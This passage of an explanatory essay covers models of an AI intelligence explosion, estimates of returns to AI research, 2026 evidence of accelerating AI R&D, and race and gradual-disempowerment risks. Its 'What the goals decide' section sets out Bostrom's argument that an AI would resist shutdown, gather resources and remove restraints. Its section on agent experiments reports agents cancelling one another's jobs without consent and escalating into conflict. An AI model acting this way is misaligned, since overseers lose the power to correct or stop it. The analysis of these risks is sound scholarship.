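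Chalmers distinguished two feedback loops that are easy to confuse. Each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one in an intelligence explosion, and a faster one in a speed explosion, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If doubling the speed of computers takes two years of a designer's own working time, then once computers are the designers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. If each new machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence would grow without limit within the same four years, although Chalmers noted that the laws of physics would halt the growth before then.

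Chalmers concluded only that superintelligence would arrive "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to build it, or deliberate prevention. All of these would stop the loop from outside. Scarce resources are harder to classify, because they might prevent machines from using an ability they have, or they might mean that the machines never had it. Chalmers admitted that this distinction was blurry, and much of the present dispute is about it.

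Neither Vinge nor Chalmers seems to have got the idea from cybernetics. Vinge's list of sources includes Good and Ulam but not Wiener, Ashby, Bateson or Maruyama, although Bateson had used the word "runaway" in the same sense. Chalmers traces the idea through Ulam, Good, Solomonoff and a 1932 science fiction story. Both mention von Neumann, who attended the Macy conferences, but for the remark that Ulam remembered, not for anything about feedback.

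### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the main question was how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are. A machine can use its thinking ability to improve itself, and the return is the extra ability it gains.

Yudkowsky began with a nuclear pile, as Turing had, but used actual measurements. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, and without them each neutron led to only 0.9946 new ones. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same gain per cycle can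 therefore produce growth about a thousand times faster if each cycle is shorter.

Yudkowsky set out several possibilities for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", each equal step in performance requires multiplying the work, so improvement grows only as the logarithm of work. A million units of work would yield about 13.8 units of improvement (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting those would add only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In the "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth speeds up gradually, because any one machine contributes very little of the total.

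The argument for an "intelligence explosion" rests partly on evidence from evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find. People also could never use the gains from agriculture or science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software. This evidence is only suggestive, because natural selection and engineering find improvements in such different ways that what was hard for evolution is a poor guide to what will be hard for engineers.

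In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the question into a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, a system's rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the point after which the system itself supplies most of the effort the "crossover". From then on, optimisation power grows with the system's ability, and whether improvement speeds up depends on how fast recalcitrance grows.

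### The loop as an equation

Forecasters now often write the loop in a form that economists had already developed for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

*A* is the level of AI software, which doubles when the same computers can do twice as much work. *R* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. For human researchers it is probably below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort raises *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort raises *A* by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

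Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much effort, so *R* is proportional to *A*:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β+λ)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

This ratio is the returns parameter. When research input grows steadily, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative input. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 1 and assumes the first doubling takes one year.

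| Who does the research | λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | First twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant human staff | any | 2 times as long | 1,023 years | about a million years |
| AI | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years | 101 years |
| AI | 1 | equally long | 10 years | 20 years |
| AI | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. The equation has the same form as von Foerster's for population, with a smaller exponent, and, as with population, something would have to stop the growth.

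At λ = 0.8 the growth is still a runaway in the ordinary sense. An increase in *A* raises the rate at which *A* grows, so amplification dominates by George Richardson's test, and the software eventually passes any level. An *r* below 1 means only that the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The loop still makes an enormous difference compared with a constant human staff. The threshold at *r* = 1 matters most for judging whether decades of progress could fit into a few months.

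How sharply growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not on the size of *r*. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is also 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

### Estimates of r

AI has not yet done all the research, so researchers estimate *r* from years when people did most of it. If software and research input both grow at steady rates, *r* is the number of times software doubles in a year divided by the number of times the input doubles. Deciding what counts as input is the hard part. In an invented example, software efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers grows by half and the computing power for their experiments quadruples.

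| What counts as research input | Doublings of input | Doublings of software | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| researchers only | 0.58 | 1.58 | 2.7 |
| computing power only | 2.00 | 1.58 | 0.8 |
| both, with equal weight | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.2 |

The same year's data are consistent with either a very sharp acceleration or none. More data of this kind would not help much, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the progress.

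Published estimates have the same weakness. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, made estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that much of the probability lies above 1, but that the estimates range from below 1 to above it. The essay calls the measures of both input and output very imperfect and argues for experiments instead.

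In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With β = 1, each doubling takes about one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about a sixth as long at the top. They concluded that the explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but was unlikely to compress more than ten.

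One reader objected that half the inputs to one of the estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence. The objection is fair, but the model is still useful for showing which guesses matter, and both an explosion and a slowdown fall well within its range of outcomes.

### Scarce computing power

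Research on AI needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, the new researchers may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

In the example of the invented year, the estimate of 1.2 gave researchers and computing power equal weight. If only the researchers multiply, *A* raises only half of the input, and the relevant *r* falls to 0.6. An estimate above 1 for research as a whole therefore does not establish that software alone could keep accelerating.

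Equal weights may also be too generous, because they let a big enough army of researchers make up for any shortage of chips. Economists allow for stricter limits with the formula

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is computing power and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the case of equal weights. Below 0, each input limits what the other can do. The table shows how much research effort increases when only the researchers multiply.

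| ρ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first two rows are almost the same with ten times the researchers but differ completely with unlimited researchers. Past data come from companies whose staff grew modestly relative to their computers, so these data can hardly distinguish between the two rows.

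In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and chips can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. The two could replace each other fairly well when the model counted all the computing power available for research, but when it measured that power relative to the size of the most advanced models, a shortage of either limited how much the other could contribute.

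The main reply to the objection depends on this choice. Daniel Eth and Davidson, summarising their argument in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If software twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, then experiments and researchers both grow in proportion to *A*. The queue doesn't lengthen, and *r* in the invented example rises back to 1.2.

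But this works only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers can learn what they need only from models close to the largest, those models grow as fast as efficiency does, and the number of useful experiments stays the same. AI might still choose better experiments, so that researchers learn more from each one. Companies could directly test how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments, and the results would be more useful than another estimate of *r* from old data.

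### Slow experiments

A training run can take months, however capable the researchers are, which adds a delay to the feedback loop. Growth can still accelerate, but a fixed delay prevents it from becoming infinite at a finite date, because the research effort at any moment comes from models whose training finished earlier.

Eth and Davidson reply that training runs can get shorter, because more efficient algorithms let a company train an equally good model in less time. But shortening the runs uses up some of the improvement that drives the loop. A fourfold gain in efficiency, for example, could halve the length of a run and leave a twofold gain for making the model better. The explosion, if it happens, is therefore slower than the equation predicts. Yudkowsky's pile illustrates this case well, since its gain is slightly above 1 and every trip around the loop includes a wait.

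### Evidence from 2026

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models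 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most with the dispute over computing power.

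Even if the estimate is right, we cannot infer from it whether *r* is above 1. At λ = 1.2 and β = 1, software has to become 32 times as efficient before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles within about a year, the more probable explanation is that AI has begun to add substantially to human effort, which would speed up growth at any value of *r*. The test will come later, when AI does most of the work and the acceleration either continues or fades. A clean test of the software loop alone would also require Anthropic's supply of chips to stay fixed.

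The report still changed some forecasts a great deal. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. (Taking 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same number.) Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 per cent.

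A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress requires a larger increase in research effort. If λ were 0.5, effort would have to rise 2.9-fold, since the square root of 2.9 is 1.7.

They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, by which they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
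|---|---|
| their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| a straight line through the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| the speed-up gained from each extra point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| staff estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

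All the update's authors now expect this researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on the same company and the same few months. Several just extend a recent trend. The full model's date also gets later when the model has to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2-fold in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote quickly and could not determine why their earlier model had failed.

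*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His description doesn't give a rate of improvement, so it is weaker evidence about speed than METR's figures. AI could do a large share of a laboratory's work while progress stayed steady, if its help only offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

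Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that improvements in software alone would set off an explosion within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both accept that AI helps with research, but Erdil doubts that a fixed pool of chips and data can support many tenfold improvements before the feedback loop dies out, and nothing published about Anthropic resolves that doubt.

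### What the goals decide

The equation has no term for the machines' goals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom treated goals as a separate matter, and so combined the two accounts of danger much as Good had, with the feedback loop determining the speed of improvement and the goals determining the harm. Yudkowsky wrote that whether an AI's great power was good or bad "would depend strictly on the AI's goal system", and that an explosion was not necessarily either. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not be kind just because it was intelligent.

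Speed matters in this picture because it removes the chance to correct a mistake in time, which was Wiener's condition for safe control. People would have many chances to correct a machine with a bad goal if it improved over decades, but perhaps none if it went from harmless to overwhelming in a month. A machine with good goals could improve just as fast without the same danger.

Goals can also change the loop, so the two are not entirely separate. Yudkowsky observed that if someone pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a heap of uranium bricks, the bricks will not push it back out. An AI might remove a comparable restraint if it stood between the AI and what it wanted. Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give a machine reasons to acquire resources, prevent people from switching it off and improve its own intelligence. A machine with such a goal would work to keep the loop's gain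 high and to remove whatever restrained it.

The loop can also pass on bad goals. Suppose each generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of giving its successor the goals people intended, and nobody can repair a failure. After ten generations, the chance that the goals are still intact is about 60 per cent. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on course to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals, and that using a flawed one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

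Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast AI would advance and how likely an intelligence explosion was. Patel identifies another important dispute between them, about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs far outnumbered and outthought them, and how reassuring it is that present AIs mostly seem nice.

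## Danger from competition among AI developers, 2013 to 2026

Most writers on self-improving AI expected the harm to come from a machine's goals. Others have argued that AI could lead to a disaster nobody intended, because of how companies, institutions or AI programs respond to one another. This argument is close to the loop account of danger, although the harm they describe doesn't always come from amplification.

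### Winning by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of building a successful AI and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

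Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

For two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, whose capabilities happen to be 1.2 and 0.9, the risk depends on what the teams know.

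- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it would then run an extra 1 per cent risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. A weak team takes more risks because it would probably have lost anyway. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 per cent.
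- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader knows that it is only 0.3 ahead. If it chose full safety, its rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7, which is much better than losing. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3 before overtaking it stops being worthwhile, so the risk is 70 per cent.

Averaged over all the capabilities these two teams might have, the risks are 0, 33 and 42 per cent. The formulas give these results for other races:

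| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous when the two are close, but can make it safer when they are far apart. If the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.2, a leader who knew both could take full precautions without losing, while one who knew only its own would run a 10 per cent risk.

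Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was much like the first case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish their scores on the same benchmarks.

This model connects the two accounts of danger. Nobody in it wants a disaster, but competition leads teams to skip the precautions meant to give the AI goals that people can live with.

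### Games and reactions

The teams in this game weigh the consequences of their choices instead of reacting by habit like the rivals in Richardson's equations. The model gives only the point at which the teams would stop changing their minds, so unlike his, it does not show how the rivalry develops over time.

Armstrong and colleagues do suggest how real teams might get there, with each reducing its safety slightly in response to the others, and they call this a "ratchet effect". Their assumptions are enough to work out an example. Suppose that two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 know no capabilities and take turns choosing the best reply to the other's latest safety level. If the first team starts at full safety, the levels are:

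1 → 0.82 → 0.70 → 0.62 → 0.57 → … → 0.50

Each cut provokes another roughly 0.6 times as large. This positive feedback loop has a gain below 1, so it settles instead of running away, but it is still extremely dangerous because it settles at a 50% chance of disaster.

Some race models contain no positive feedback, because the competitors don't react to each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants to maximise its own capability minus ψ (the "rivalry coefficient") times its rival's. A country can't lower its rival's capability by being careful, so it does best to cut safety to the minimum, whatever the rival does and whatever the size of ψ. Each country makes this choice independently, and both end up in danger.

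People in one experiment did respond to each other's moves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, or that their general attitude to risk would matter. In further analysis, the researchers found that the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled if the opponent had just made one, and that players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks.

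This is useful evidence that racers react to each other, but it needs to be replicated because the researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed. It also doesn't show that the reactions grow.

There does not yet seem to be a good model that applies Richardson-type equations to competition between AI companies or between states. The closest is in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) by Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists who cite Richardson. In their model, attackers and defenders of computer systems both use AI, and each side's capability drives the other's. Defenders who rely on detection have to keep catching up with the attackers, whereas removing a dangerous function from a system protects it against attackers of any strength. The numbers are only illustrative, and an attacker and a defender are not much like two companies selling similar products.

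*AI Sovereignty* (2026) models states that compete over AI, including the delay between noticing a gap and building the capacity to fill it. But the model is qualitative, so, like Maruyama's diagram, it cannot show whether a race would settle.

Richardson's equations may also be a poor fit for competition over AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports an argument by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that this competition fails the standard test for an arms race. His reasons are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than in a real arms race.

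### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that grows gradually, with no end point to race towards and no sudden jump in AI ability. They argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well mainly because these systems depend on human work and thought. People also steer the systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen the systems run without people's work.

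About 60 per cent of US national output goes to pay for labour, and about 70 per cent of output is consumer spending. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people will lose business to firms that use AI. People then earn less and spend less, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they cannot treat all of them too badly. States that rely on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI in its police and civil service might need its citizens even less.

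Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI programs wrote and spread much of what people read and watched, a harmful belief could outlast the people it harmed.

The next step in the argument is that these changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and make more money. Remedies may only move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies to support citizens who no longer earn wages, those citizens rely on a state that no longer needs them.

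The argument therefore has two independent parts. One is the loss of a correction, much like Wiener's complaint that large societies lack the restraints of a village. The other is a positive feedback loop between institutions. The loss of correction could do great damage alone, because AI that was cheaper at everything would push people out of all three systems even if the systems did not affect one another. The loop might add a little to that damage or a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues show the direction of the influences but not their strength, so their argument cannot establish a runaway.

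### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AIs invest it for them. He accepts that most people might lose their influence, but he expects it to pass to a small human elite. Only a few dozen people control the leading companies and states. If their AIs were honest, these people would learn in time that they were about to lose control, and they would have a strong reason to co-operate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears.

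Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that people without wages have nothing to live on if they lose their savings. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has little say in how the government spends them. This example also supports Davidson, since English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, which people noticed.

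Davidson's objection is a strong argument against the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it gives the majority of people, who own little capital, much less reassurance.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include only positive feedback, as though nobody would organise to stop a catastrophe. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, voting and protest, and explain how AI might weaken each of them. But Jedlička is right that conflict could change the outcome, and nobody has shown that resistance would be too weak or come too late.

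### Agents that work for different people

Some of these ideas are now testable on a small scale. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. There were four simulated settings:

- Researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs.
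- Programmers wanted to get their corrections into shared code before a deadline.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person had a special request.

The table gives results for two Claude models, with teams whose agents could message each other. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable value. The third is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to give up a slot.

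| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget managed only 7 and 2 per cent.

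Separate agents produced worse group outcomes, but amplification explains little of the difference. With the computing budget, the main problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent, which is nearly the opposite of an arms race. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank one another's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

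When groups ordered food or booked trips, the problem was that information arrived late. Somebody almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen the message before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. The researchers then reran the Claude teams' failures and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun unchanged.

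Separation was not harmful in itself. Clinic teams did better than the coordinator once their instructions told them to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on what other callers told them and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. With the computing budget, teams of four or eight also did better than the coordinator if an extra agent led them and ranked the jobs by value. Paliskara and colleagues point out that users who happen to share a resource may have no such leader.

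Two other experiments found harm from agents thinking too much alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take, then warned them that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running a model called Sol completed an average of 6 of 8 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. In both experiments, the agents made the same choice from the same information, which can cause crowding without any feedback.

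An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 is a better candidate for escalation. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes how three copies of Claude received contradictory tasks on a shared system. Paliskara and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that agents with incompatible goals can readily escalate into a "turf war". This resembles the neighbours with the loud music, since the agents' instructions guaranteed that they could not all succeed.

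### Where the arguments came from

Few of these authors seem to have taken their ideas from cybernetics. Armstrong and colleagues call their model an arms race, but they take their method from game theory and cite Good and Chalmers, not Richardson or Wiener. Paliskara and colleagues build on earlier research into groups of AI agents and cite no cybernetician.

*Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to the cyberneticians in vocabulary, since it describes feedback loops and looks for ways to keep whole societies on course. But its main text draws on economics, political science, theories of cultural evolution and earlier writing on AI risk, and it cites none of the cyberneticians. Its warning about "shifting the burden" uses a stock phrase of system dynamics, the field behind *The Limits to Growth*, so there may be an indirect link that the citations do not show. The clearest documented influence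 is Richardson's on Nagaraj and Lee, and his equations predate cybernetics.
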